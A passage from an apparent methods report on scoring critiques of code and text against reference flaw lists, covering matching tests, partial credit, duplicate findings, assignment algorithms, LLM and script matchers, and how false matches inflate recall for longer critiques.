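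Matching can be slow even with a definite rule. Capra asked 44 evaluators to watch the same ten-minute recording of people using a film website. Building a master list of 41 problems and matching the evaluators' descriptions to it took her, an assistant and three judges about 170 hours. Only 151 of the 378 descriptions matched listed problems one to one. In the rest, evaluators had described a problem more than once, put several problems into one description, or done both.

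People may also match differently when they work together. In *Problems of Consolidating Usability Problems*, Law and Hvannberg had ten students merge duplicate problems alone, and then in pairs about a week later. The students merged 39% of the problems from one task and 51% from another when alone, but 81% and 77% in pairs. Quite a few combined problems they had previously kept separate, and Law and Hvannberg suspected social pressure to agree. Some increase was expected, though, because each pair was combining two lists drawn from the same material and so had more duplicates to find. A later study with 45 novices, *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined*, found no significant difference between people who merged alone and people who merged in pairs, so it is doubtful that working together makes matchers more lenient in general.

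People who judge whether two findings match may not be able to explain their decisions. Hvannberg and colleagues interviewed eight novices as they worked. The novices could give clear reasons for calling something a usability problem but struggled to justify merging two problems, whether they worked alone or in pairs.

### Whether a correct matching exists

Most scoring of critiques assumes that a finding either names the listed flaw or doesn't, and that matchers can get this wrong. Hornbæk and Frøkjær came to doubt this assumption while studying the evaluator effect, the tendency of usability evaluators in similar conditions to report different problems.

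Any-two agreement, the usual measure of the effect, divides the number of problems that both evaluators in a pair found by the number that at least one of them found, then averages the results over all pairs. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies and found average agreement ranging from 5% to 65%. Such figures depend on how findings are matched as well as on what evaluators notice, though researchers had mostly read them as evidence that evaluators notice different things. If we count only the findings that match reference flaws, protocol A found R1 to R3 and protocol B found R1 to R4, so their agreement is 3/4, or 75%. If A's finding for R1 was the one about line 40, and a strict matcher treats it as a separate problem, the two protocols share two problems out of five and agreement falls to 40%.

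In a second experiment, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and match the resulting problems, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40% whether individuals, teams or experts did the matching, but these groups disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar. Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded that matching is a key determinant of the evaluator effect. They proposed treating matching as a way to make sense of problems, without assuming that a correct matching exists. *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods*, a later critique of the field, went further and included the belief that usability problems are real in its list of seven dogmas.

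The case that matching has a right answer is strongest for software. The program crashes on an empty file however anyone describes it, and a check at line 12 stops the crash. Somebody who says that line 12 leaves the file open has not found that flaw, and no sensible purpose would make the two a match. Disagreement among matchers doesn't prove that there is no right answer, since doctors also disagree about X-rays and some of them are wrong. Many of the matchers in the usability studies were students who had to work from short descriptions of other people's difficulties. On this view, matching is a measurement with errors, which better reports and more careful matchers would reduce.

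The case against it rests on disagreements that more information would not settle. Two programmers can know everything about lines 12, 40 and 55 and still disagree about whether the overseer who reported line 40 found R1, because one thinks of the flaw as the missing check and the other thinks of it as the crash. Which idea is more useful depends on what the critique is for. The finding is enough for somebody deciding whether to release the program, who needs to know that it crashes on an empty file, but somebody repairing the program needs to know about line 12. The experts' disagreement with the teams is what we would expect if people bring different purposes to the task and nobody has told them which to adopt.

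Both arguments seem right about different parts of the problem. Once the experimenters have stated a precise test, there is a correct answer about whether many findings about code match a listed flaw, and a matcher can get it wrong. But no fact about the program makes "same consequence" a more correct test than "same fix". Usability problems leave more room for doubt than bugs do, since they depend on what users want and expect. Critiques of summaries or legal arguments probably fall in between.

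The choice of test can change which protocol scores higher. Suppose A's finding for R1 was the one about line 40, B's was the one about main.py, and all other matches hold under every test.

| Test | Recall of A | Recall of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same consequence | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Same fix | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Same place | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

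With one disputed finding in each critique, the gap in recall doubles under the same-fix test and B overtakes A on F1. Under the place test, A leads on F1 again. B has higher recall in every row. Under the consequence and place tests, this is only because B found R4, which A missed. Under the same-fix test, B would have higher recall even without R4, because B's finding for R1 counts and A's does not.

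If a correct matching exists, a published recall of 0.60 is an estimate of a true value. Readers then need to know how often the matcher errs, which experimenters can measure by comparing its decisions with a carefully checked set. If there is no correct matching, 0.60 is only the recall under one test as one matcher applied it. A reader can still compare two protocols that the same matcher scored by the same test, but has little reason to compare 0.60 from one study with 0.45 from another that used a different test. In either case, experimenters should publish the test, the findings and the matches, so that a reader who would have decided differently about line 40 can recalculate the score.

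## Partial matches, duplicates and findings that cover several flaws

Even with an agreed test for matching, some findings are only partly right. Experimenters can accept such a finding, reject it or give it partial credit.

To give part of the credit, the matcher assigns each matched pair a weight w between 0 and 1. The scores become

precision P = (sum of the weights) / (number of findings)

recall R = (sum of the weights) / (number of reference flaws)

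F1 = 2 × (sum of the weights) / (number of findings + number of reference flaws)

If every weight is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary scores.

Giving half credit for partial matches is an old convention. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which the US government sponsored from 1987 to 1997, competing programs read texts such as news articles and filled in forms about the events described. A scorer compared the forms with an answer key written by people. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, by Chinchor and Sundheim, defines recall as the number of correct entries plus half the number of partly correct ones, divided by the number of entries the program should have produced. Precision is the same sum divided by the number of entries the program did produce.

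*Bigger Isn't Always Better* also counts a partial match as half a true positive when scoring code review. A script handles the clear cases, and a model judges findings that are in the right file but differ from the listed bug in line or type. Others use finer scales. McAleese and colleagues, for example, had people rate from 1 to 7 how well a critique covered a given bug.

Half credit also means something quite different in speech translation than in code review. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) follows a rule from the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, which gives a program full credit for marking an error with the right severity and half credit for marking it with the wrong one.

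### Half credit in the worked example

So far, all four of protocol B's matches have counted in full. Suppose that two of them, for R3 and R4, identify the right lines but give the wrong cause, while all three of protocol A's matches have the right lines and the right cause.

| Credit for B's two near misses | Precision of B | Recall of B | F1 of B | Recall of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
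| Half | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| None | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Depending on the rule, B's recall is higher than A's, equal to it or lower. A has higher precision (0.75) and a higher F1 (0.67) under all three rules. The same ten findings could therefore be used to claim that the AI critic raised recall by a third, left it unchanged or cut it by a third.

Experimenters can avoid this choice by scoring place and explanation separately. B's recall is then 0.80 for place and 0.40 for explanation, and A's is 0.60 for both. B's half-credit recall of 0.60 is the average of its two scores, so it doesn't show that B locates more flaws than A but misdiagnoses half of those it locates. The drawback is that two scores may not give a single ranking.

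*iCodeReviewer* (2025), which tests an AI system that reviews code for security problems, separately measures how well the system identifies the type of problem, how often it also finds the right location, and how good the written comment is. The paper sorts comments into four groups: fully accurate, related but inexact, misleading, and about some other security problem.

### Arguments for and against partial credit

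Partial credit keeps information that yes-or-no scoring discards. A programmer who knows that something is wrong near line 12 has much less code to search than one who knows nothing. If near misses earn no credit, recall is the same in both cases, and precision is lower with the near miss than without it. B's precision would rise from 0.20 to 2/8 = 0.25 if it left out its two near misses.

Precision and recall penalize a wrong answer twice, as one missing answer and one spurious answer. Chinchor and Sundheim thought this reasonable in many cases, but not when the answer was partly correct. The main score at MUC-5 was therefore an error rate in which a wrong answer counted as one error and a partly correct answer as half an error. B has two half errors, one missed flaw and six unmatched findings, so its error rate is 8/11 = 0.73, compared with 3/6 = 0.50 for A.

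The main argument against partial credit is that a near miss, such as the false claim that line 12 never closes the file, can lead a programmer to fix the wrong thing. A weight can't go below 0, so recall can't show that a finding did more harm than no finding at all.

Half credit also encourages guessing. Under the F1 formula, adding a finding with weight w raises the score whenever w is greater than half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, a near miss worth half a point always raises the score, as long as no other finding has already matched that flaw. An overseer who flags line 12 but admits to not knowing what is wrong with it gets no more credit than one who confidently gives the wrong cause, and guessing a cause offers a chance of full credit.

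Much of the disagreement comes from treating incomplete answers and false ones alike. The MUC-4 scoring rules, *Guidelines for Scoring Mismatches Between System Responses and Answer Key*, allow partial credit for both. If an attack took place in Medellín, Colombia, a program that answers "Colombia" gets partial credit. A program that answers "Cali, Colombia" may get it too, even though anyone who relies on that answer will look in the wrong city.

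The same distinction applies to critiques. "Line 40 divides by zero when there are no orders" is true but incomplete, whereas "line 12 never closes the file" is false. It seems sensible to give partial credit for the incomplete finding and none for the false one, and to record separately that the overseer looked in the right place. Under that rule, B's recall is 0.40.

The conference organisers were wary of partial credit. Under the MUC-4 guidelines, scorers had to count an answer as incorrect if they had any doubt, and *MUC-7 Test Scores* states that the last conference gave no partial credit.

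Some evidence suggests that yes-or-no decisions are also easier to automate. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) compared automatic scores for AI-written code reviews with human judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with people was 0.67 on whether a comment identified the listed defect and 0.55 on the comment's quality. This doesn't tell us much about half credit, though, because the quality grade covered usefulness, relevance and clarity, not how closely the comment matched the defect.

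### Credit for overlapping passages

If overseers mark passages, experimenters can weight each match by how much the marked passage overlaps the listed one. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) describes how a program can always be right by marking the whole sentence if any overlap earns full credit, and how one unimportant extra word makes an answer wrong if only an exact match counts.

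*Overview of ADoBo 2021* (2021) reports on a competition to find foreign borrowings in Spanish news. The competition used exact matching because a program that recognised only the most common English words would otherwise have earned credit for "on" and "the" in "on the rocks".

Between these extremes, the details of the rule can still favour one style of marking. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) tests a system that marks errors in Arabic machine translation. Widening the marked passages improved its score by 0.0090 under a rule that counts overlapping characters, but by only 0.0019 under a rule that pairs passages and gives partial credit. The wider marks covered more of each error but also more correct text. The equivalent in code review is reporting lines 1–60 for a bug on line 12.

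### Pairing findings with flaws

Under a one-to-one rule, each finding can match at most one flaw and each flaw at most one finding. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) uses such a rule to prevent duplicate credit. If some findings resemble several flaws, the matcher also needs a way to choose between the possible pairs.

An obvious method is to go through the findings in the order the overseer listed them and match each one to the most similar flaw that hasn't been matched yet. Suppose the matcher scores similarity from 0 to 1 and accepts pairs that score at least 0.5. As before, R1 is the missing check for an empty file and R2 is the loop that skips the last order.

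| Finding, in the order listed | Similarity to R1 | Similarity to R2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Lines 10–16 of input.py fail on some files." | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| "Line 40 of report.py divides by zero when there are no orders." | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The simple method matches the finding about lines 10–16 to R1, its closest match. The finding about line 40 is then left with R2, which it hardly resembles, so the critique gets one match. The best overall assignment gets two matches by pairing lines 10–16 with R2 and line 40 with R1. If these were two of A's three matches, matching in the listed order would lower A's recall from 0.60 to 0.40. If the overseer had written the two sentences in reverse order, the simple method would have found both matches.

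Starting with the most similar pair doesn't help here, because that pair is again lines 10–16 and R1. Chinchor and Dungca explain in *Four Scorers and Seven Years Ago* that the MUC-6 scorer took pairs in this order and broke ties arbitrarily, so an answer could lose its best partner to another answer.

In *The Need for Accurate Alignment in Natural Language System Evaluation*, Kehler, Appelt and Bear describe a case from a news article about two executives who had left the same company. Two ways of pairing a program's answers with the answer key were tied. The scorer happened to pick the wrong one, so the program scored 69.4 out of 100 instead of 75.0.

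This problem is easy to avoid for a plain list of flaws, though the MUC forms were harder to pair because they referred to one another. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity, and with ten findings and five flaws it takes a computer almost no time. Experimenters still have to define the best assignment, because the one with the most matches may not have the highest total. For example, one pair that scores 0.9 has a higher total than two pairs that score 0.4 each.

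An assignment that maximises the score can also give too much credit if the test for an acceptable pair is weak. At MUC-6, two forms could be paired if they shared a single value. One article reported that Julian Mounter had resigned as chief executive of Star TV. A program missed this and reported that Rupert Murdoch had become chief executive of News Corp. Both forms described a "Mr.", a company and a chief executive, so the scorer paired them and gave the false report an F1 of 0.571, the same score that a mostly accurate account of Mounter's departure would have earned.

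Kehler and colleagues calculated that if the program had also described a second event equally well, removing the false report would have lowered its F1 from 0.571 to 0.372. They then rescored 53 versions of their own program with a stricter matching test. In 90 of the 1,378 pairs of versions, the stricter test reversed which one scored higher. They did not think this had compromised the MUC-6 results, but they recommended deciding what counts as a match independently of calculating the score. For critiques, that means first deciding which findings could count as which flaws, then looking for the best assignment among those pairs.

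### Duplicate findings

If several findings can match one flaw, or one finding can match several flaws, precision and recall require separate counts of true positives. For precision, count the findings that match at least one flaw. For recall, count the flaws that match at least one finding. With partial credit, each finding adds the weight of its best match to the precision count, and each flaw adds the weight of its best match to the recall count.

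Adding up all the weights instead can raise recall above 1. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark for finding fallacies in text, identifies this fault in an earlier measure. In one of its examples, a program marks two separate parts of a listed passage. The earlier measure counts both parts and gives a recall of 1, while *MAFALDA* counts only the larger part and gives 0.6.

Suppose again that all four of B's matches earn full credit, and that two of its six unmatched findings repeat what it reported about R1. The one-to-one rule left them unmatched because R1 was already matched. Suppose also that two of the other four duplicate each other. B's recall is 0.80 however the experimenters treat these repeats, but its precision depends on how they treat them.

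| Treatment of duplicates | Precision of B | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Ignore repeats of a matched finding | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Merge all repeated findings before matching | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Credit every one that matches a flaw | 6/10 = 0.60 | 0.69 |

A's F1 is 0.67. B scores lower than A if duplicates count as false positives, the same if the matcher merges them, and higher if each duplicate counts as a true positive.

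Counting duplicates as false findings rewards short critiques without repetition. But it also penalises an overseer who reports the crashes at lines 40 and 55 separately, although both findings are true and a programmer might want to know about both. Ignoring duplicates removes that penalty, but then repetition doesn't lower a critique's score.

Merging also helps when one finding gives the right place and another the right cause, because together they may describe the flaw completely. But the matcher has to decide which findings describe the same flaw, which can be as hard as matching them to the list. Merging also favours an overseer who offers several rival diagnoses of one crash, if the matcher combines them and credits the best.

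If every duplicate gets credit, repeating a correct finding raises precision. For example, if B repeated its finding about R1 another ninety times, its precision would rise to 0.96. *FLAWS* credits duplicates this way. Each finding is an excerpt from a scientific paper and counts as correct if it contains a listed excerpt or lies within one, so two findings about the same passage can both be correct. A longer excerpt is also more likely to contain a listed one.

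Duplicates take time to read but are not false findings, so it seems best to report their number separately and leave them out of the precision calculation.

### One finding that covers several flaws

The reverse problem arises when an overseer puts several flaws into one finding. Suppose R3 is that line 20 of input.py accepts negative prices, and the overseer in protocol A wrote, "input.py doesn't check for an empty file, skips the last order and accepts negative prices." A's critique now has two findings, this one and the one that matches no known flaw.

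| Treatment of the combined finding | Precision of A | Recall of A | F1 of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for one flaw | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Half credit for each of the three | 0.5/2 = 0.25 | 1.5/5 = 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Full credit for all three | 1/2 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Split into three findings before matching | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.67 |

Crediting each entry with only one flaw favours overseers who list every flaw separately. A's recall falls from 0.60 to 0.20 because of how A divided the flaws into entries, which is hard to defend if the aim is to learn what A noticed.

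*Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for finding false statements in AI-written text, includes a milder rule. A one-to-one match earns full credit. When one marked passage covers several listed errors, or several marked passages cover one error, each passage involved earns 0.8. A's recall would then be 3 × 0.8 / 5 = 0.48. The rule still penalises the overseer's way of writing, but much less.

Giving a finding full credit for every flaw it covers rewards sweeping statements such as "this program mishandles its input", which might cover the whole list. Half credit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The MUC-4 guidelines allowed scorers to spread partial credit over several entries, so a program that answered "vehicles" could get partial credit for an ambulance, a fuel truck and a station wagon. If a matcher gave one vague sentence half credit for each of the five reference flaws, that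 sentence alone would have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.50, which is higher than the F1 of 0.40 that B's ten findings earned under half credit.

Splitting a finding before matching works better in these cases, as long as each part names a problem specific enough to fix. The sentence about empty files, the last order and negative prices splits into three findings, but "this program mishandles its input" is too vague to count as even one.

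## How reliable the matching is

Every way of awarding credit relies on the matcher applying its test correctly. A matcher can wrongly accept a pair, which credits the overseer with a flaw the overseer missed, or wrongly reject one, which denies credit for a flaw the overseer found. Wrong acceptances tend to raise measured recall and precision, and wrong rejections lower them. How often each error happens depends a good deal on whether the matcher is a person, a script or a language model.

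### People, scripts and models

People can tell what a finding means, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. How much they disagree depends partly on the question. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security independently judged whether 50 findings matched known vulnerabilities, and they agreed on all 50. Agreement is easier to reach on a narrow yes-or-no question like this, and easier still if many of the findings are obviously unrelated to the known flaws. People may also favour one protocol if they know which critiques it produced, so experimenters should hide this from them.

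Scripts are cheap and give the same answer every time, but they can be consistently wrong. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used one to match AI reviews with 150 planted errors in thirty Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. The script compares each finding with every listed error and picks the one with the most points, provided it has at least 2. The points come from three sources:

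- 3 points if both name the same line, or 1 point if their lines are within five of each other
- up to 4 points for shared words, depending on what fraction of the entry's keywords the finding contains
- 1 point if both give the same type of error

A shared line number is therefore enough to earn credit. For example, the false claim that line 12 of input.py never closes the file would earn credit for R1. A finding four lines away from a listed error also reaches 2 points if it gives the right type, even if it shares no words with the entry. Song acknowledges that the script can credit findings that don't identify the error, and did not check its matches by hand.

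Counting shared words can also miss more of one overseer's correct findings than another's, which distorts the comparison more than missing them equally would. Song's list was in Korean. In one run, 20 of the 30 reviews that the original model wrote in a fresh session were in English, while most reviews in the other conditions were in Korean. The script may have missed correct findings in the English reviews, and nobody has measured how many.

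A language model that reads both descriptions can recognise the same flaw in different words or a different language. *From Static to Dynamic* compared several automatic matching methods before choosing one for its code-review benchmark, MCR-Bench. Four senior developers judged whether a sample of AI-written comments identified the listed defects. The paper then measured how well each method agreed with the developers, using weighted kappa, which penalises large discrepancies more than small ones.

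| Method | Agreement with the developers |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (two standard measures) | 0.21 and 0.27 |
| A model grades the comment's quality | 0.55 to 0.60 |
| A model decides whether the comment hits the defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

The ranges cover three judge models. The hit-or-miss judges had an advantage because they answered the same question as the developers. But the result is a strong argument against measuring matches by word overlap, as many earlier code-review benchmarks did. Even the best judge, at 0.73, disagreed with the developers fairly often.

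Experimenters can save money by using a script to decide the easy cases. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a script decides about 70% of cases and a model decides the rest. The script accepts a finding of a compatible type within five lines of the listed bug, and it rejects any finding in a file without a listed bug. Like the place test, it could therefore accept the false claim about line 12 and reject the correct explanation that points to main.py, without the model checking either.

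### PROBE's two-step matcher

PROBE also combines a script with a model, but its script can only reject pairs. Paina and colleagues compare every finding in a software project with every reference bug in it, so they needed a first step that takes little compute. The script computes six measures of similarity for each pair and keeps the pair if any one of them reaches its threshold.

| What the script compares | Threshold |
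|---|---|
| Line ranges in the same file | 0.02 |
| Meaning of the title, description and code | 0.65 |
| Meaning of the title and description | 0.57 |
| Words in the code | 0.60 |
| Names and other words in the description and code | 0.10 |
| Names of the functions that the code calls | 0.22 |

A score of 1 means identical, and the last three measures give rare words more weight than common ones. The thresholds are low because keeping a wrong pair costs only a little money, but a discarded match can't be recovered. Paina and colleagues chose them to keep all 217 matches that the model had confirmed in a set of 3,770 pairs. On new data, the thresholds kept 472 of 474 matches.

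In the second step, Gemini 3.5 Flash receives the two descriptions with their line numbers and code, but not the similarity scores, and judges whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. The exact prompt is looser than the two-way same-fix test because it also allows a match when one bug is part of the other and fixing the larger one fixes the smaller. The finding about line 40 of report.py would therefore match R1, although it fails the two-way test. Paina and colleagues merged duplicates in their own list with a stricter prompt that required both entries to describe the same defect.

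The matcher's validation set contained 307 findings from three projects, which form 17,177 pairs within the same project. Experts had confirmed 67 of these pairs as matches. The script kept 2.7% of the pairs, including all 67 matches. Over five runs, the matcher's precision (the share of accepted pairs that were real matches) averaged 98.8%, and its recall (the share of real matches it accepted) averaged 97.6%. Each run found 65 or 66 of the 67 matches and accepted at most one wrong pair. In the first run, the model also read the 16,708 pairs that the script would have discarded, and it rejected them all. The few errors involved three pairs where it was debatable whether one repair would fix both bugs.

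These results are very good, but the validation compared findings with other findings, whereas the benchmark compares findings with reference bugs. Paina and colleagues had also partly tuned one of the thresholds on the same three projects. Most wrong pairs were easy to reject because they described unrelated code. One wrong acceptance gives an error rate of 0.006% across all 17,110 wrong pairs, but 0.25% across the roughly 400 that the script did not reject. An error rate per pair is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs it covers.

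### Three judges of the same reviews

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. Its verified set has 174 code changes from open-source Python projects, each of which introduced one bug that somebody later fixed. Nine systems reviewed the changes. Eight came from running four models both in a single pass and with Reflexion, a method in which the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own review. The ninth was the commercial product Gemini Code Assist.

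Three judge models then read the same comments and labelled each a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. The detection rate is the share of changes with at least one hit, which is the same as recall because each change has only one known bug on its list.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 26.4% | 31.0% | 29.3% |
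| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 32.2% | 34.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 21.3% | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 28.2% | 37.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, single pass | 12.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Reflexion | 19.5% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, single pass | 5.8% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Reflexion | 12.1% | 12.6% | 15.5% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 7.5% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the judges agreed on the direction of differences but not on the scores themselves. Reflexion raised the detection rate for every model under every judge, and the increase was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 comparisons. Scores differed most on the usefulness rate, the share of comments that a judge labelled either a hit or a valid suggestion. For GPT-5-mini in a single pass, this rate was 95.5% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 36.6% with DeepSeek. The judges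 were closer on detection, probably because they could compare each comment with a known bug.

The judges didn't always agree on which system was better. With Reflexion, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5-mini by 4 points when Claude was the judge, but lost by about 3 points with either of the other judges. DeepSeek ranked single-pass GPT-OSS 20B above Gemini Code Assist, while the other two judges ranked it below. These gaps are small compared with the statistical uncertainty from testing only 174 changes. Using the same judge for every system, as Pereira and colleagues recommend, makes comparisons fairer but doesn't establish which of two systems with close scores is better.

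They also tried strict, balanced and lenient versions of the judges' prompt on GPT-5.2's comments. The table gives the detection rate for a single pass, then the rate with Reflexion.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25.9%, 32.8% | 24.7%, 32.2% | 21.8%, 30.5% |
| Balanced | 26.4%, 32.2% | 31.0%, 34.5% | 29.3%, 32.2% |
| Lenient | 27.0%, 32.2% | 23.6%, 31.6% | 26.4%, 29.3% |

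Reflexion helped in all nine combinations, but the improvement ranged from about 3 points to almost 9. The names of the prompts are misleading. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, detection rates were lower under the lenient prompt than under the strict one, and the usefulness rate of the single-pass comments was 35.4% under the lenient prompt, compared with 99.1% under the balanced one. The wording probably explains this. Under the balanced prompt, a comment counts as a hit if it merely relates to the known bug, and only really unhelpful comments count as noise. The lenient prompt includes an instruction to be generous but no definitions of the labels.

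To check one of the judges, Claude, against people, two software engineers and a technical director labelled 60 comments from GPT-5.2 with Reflexion. Claude gave the same label as the majority of the experts on 71.7% of the comments. Any two experts gave the same label on 48% to 75% of the comments, depending on the pair.

Two results suggest that Claude was less reliable than another expert would be. On the 17 comments where it disagreed with the majority of the three experts, no expert had chosen its label. Pereira and colleagues also tested statistically whether Claude could replace each expert in turn, giving it an allowance, from 0 to 1, for being cheaper and faster than a person. Claude could replace none of the experts with an allowance of 0.2 or less, two of them at 0.3, and all three at 0.5. Whether it is an acceptable substitute therefore depends on how much accuracy the experimenters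 would give up to save the experts' time.

The 71.7% figure probably understates how reliable Claude was for measuring recall. Claude agreed well with the experts about hits, and its most common error was to call a hit a valid suggestion, which would make the detection rate slightly too low. Some of the disagreement among the experts was presumably about whether a comment was useful, which doesn't affect recall. But the check covered only 60 comments from one system, and nobody checked the other two judges against people. Claude also belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the reference descriptions, so it may favour comments with similar wording.

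### Why wrong matches favour long critiques

The matcher can wrongly pair a flaw the overseer missed with one of the overseer's findings, and so count the flaw as caught. Longer critiques create more chances for this error.

Let q be the probability that the matcher accepts a wrong pair, and n the number of findings. If the errors are independent, the matcher correctly rejects all n findings for a missed flaw with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The flaw therefore gets accidental credit with probability

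1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A model that matches findings to known flaws could plausibly have a false-match rate of 1%. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) used a small language model to decide whether complaints about a text pointed to marked passages, and the model falsely matched 1% of shuffled pairs in a control. At that rate, a missed flaw would be wrongly counted as found 3.9% of the time with protocol A's four findings and 9.6% with protocol B's ten.

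If the overseer's true recall is R and the matcher never rejects a right pair, the expected value of measured recall is

R + (1 − R)(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

| Critique | True recall | Measured recall if q = 1% | Measured recall if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A, 4 findings | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.674 |
| Protocol B, 10 findings | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.880 |
| Same flaws as A, 10 findings | 0.600 | 0.638 | 0.761 |
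| No real flaws, 10 findings | 0.000 | 0.096 | 0.401 |

A and B gain similar amounts, because B has more findings but only one missed flaw that could get accidental credit. The bias is clearer in the third row, where an overseer finds the same three flaws as A but pads the critique with six more findings. The padded critique's measured recall is 2.2 points higher than A's at an error rate of 1%, and 8.6 points higher at 5%. Testing more programs would not remove this gap, because the bias always favours the longer critique.

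The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If an entry is vague, for example, the matcher may wrongly accept several findings for it. The errors then cluster on a few entries, and fewer missed flaws get credit. But as long as the average error rate is 1%, the chance of accidental credit can't exceed 4% for A or 10% for B, however the errors are related.

A one-to-one rule reduces the bias because only unmatched findings, one in A and six in B, can then be paired with a missed flaw. At an error rate of 1%, the chance that a missed flaw gets credit falls to about 1% for A and 5.9% for B. However, B's chance is now about six times A's, up from about two and a half times.

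Even a 1% rate of false matches would greatly inflate recall when there are hundreds of findings. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) generates up to 512 possible criticisms of a single scientific paper. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly matched to a given known flaw, a flaw that none of them identified would still be counted as found 99.4% of the time.

PROBE has the same problem of scale. The run with the highest recall contained 8,285 findings from 20 projects, or about 414 per project. At a false-match rate of 1% per pair, nearly every missed bug would have received credit, but measured recall was only 20.8%, so the matcher's error rate must be far below 1%. If it is one in 17,110, the highest rate in the validation runs, roughly 2.4% of missed bugs would get accidental credit. Recall rises almost in step with the number of findings, and accidental matches at that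 rate could account for only a small part of the rise.

### What to publish about a matcher

A study should publish its matching rule and full prompt, because a summary can leave out details that change the score. For example, "lenient" poorly describes the CR-Bench-v2 prompt that gave some of the lowest scores. PROBE lets a finding match if it describes just part of a bug, but this is clear only from the exact prompt. The rule should also specify whether several findings can match the same flaw, since this affects how often findings get credit by accident.

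The study should also report how often the matcher accepts wrong pairs and how often it rejects right ones, because a high overall agreement rate can hide frequent errors of one kind. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that detect bugs, compares its model judge with the majority vote of three people and publishes the counts for all four combinations of accept and reject. In one set of 100 items, the judge and the majority agreed on 89, but the judge accepted 7 of the 37 items that the majority had rejected. Over all six sets, agreement was 92.7%, and the judge accepted 8.6% of the items that people rejected. An error rate like that would matter a lot for a critique with ten findings.

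Small samples can't establish a low error rate. If a matcher wrongly accepts 1% of wrong pairs, a check of 50 wrong pairs will find no errors about 61% of the time. It takes about 300 wrong pairs without an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. Another option is to check every accepted match, which is practical if there aren't many. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* did this and found only one false acceptance. However, this check can't find right pairs that the matcher rejected. In the paper's separate sample of 50 findings, the matcher agreed with two students on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two.

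An easy way to find wrong acceptances is to compare findings with a list that belongs to something else, so that any match must be an error. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) tests its scoring script by comparing answers with the answer keys of other tasks from the same software project. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) compares AI feedback on one scientific paper with human reviews of another from the same journal and field, to see whether the feedback is generic. Such tests probably underestimate the error rate, because two flaws in the same program are easier to confuse than flaws in different programs. For example, the program in the worked example could have several problems near line 12, and a matcher might mistake one of them for another even if it never confuses them with flaws in a different program.

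Finally, the study should score the same critiques with a second matcher, preferably from a different family of models. For *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a second matcher reproduced 92% of the first's decisions in one experimental condition and 96% in another, though no person had read them. Two models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right. A model's agreement with another model can also differ from its agreement with people. In *Dude* (2026), which looks for discrepancies between scientific papers and their code, the model judge agreed with people on 47 of 50 cases but with a second model on only 44.

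The second matcher is most informative when it changes the result. If one matcher ranks protocol A higher and the other ranks protocol B higher, as happened with the two best systems in CR-Bench-v2, the study has not established which is better.

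## Real flaws that the list lacks

Reference lists are rarely complete, so a finding that matches nothing on the list may be an unlisted valid flaw, meaning a real problem that the overseer noticed but the people who made the list missed. Very good overseers often find such flaws, so counting every unmatched finding as an error can penalize the best overseers most.

In the worked example, A has one unmatched finding and B has six. Suppose someone investigates all seven, a step known as adjudication. A's finding is false. Two of B's are false, but the other four describe separate bugs that nobody had listed. One of these bugs makes each new report overwrite the previous one.

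### Four policies for unlisted flaws

Experimenters can count every finding that matches no flaw on the list as false. Alternatively, they can identify which of these findings are real flaws and then leave those out of the precision calculation, count them as correct, or add them to the list and score both protocols again.

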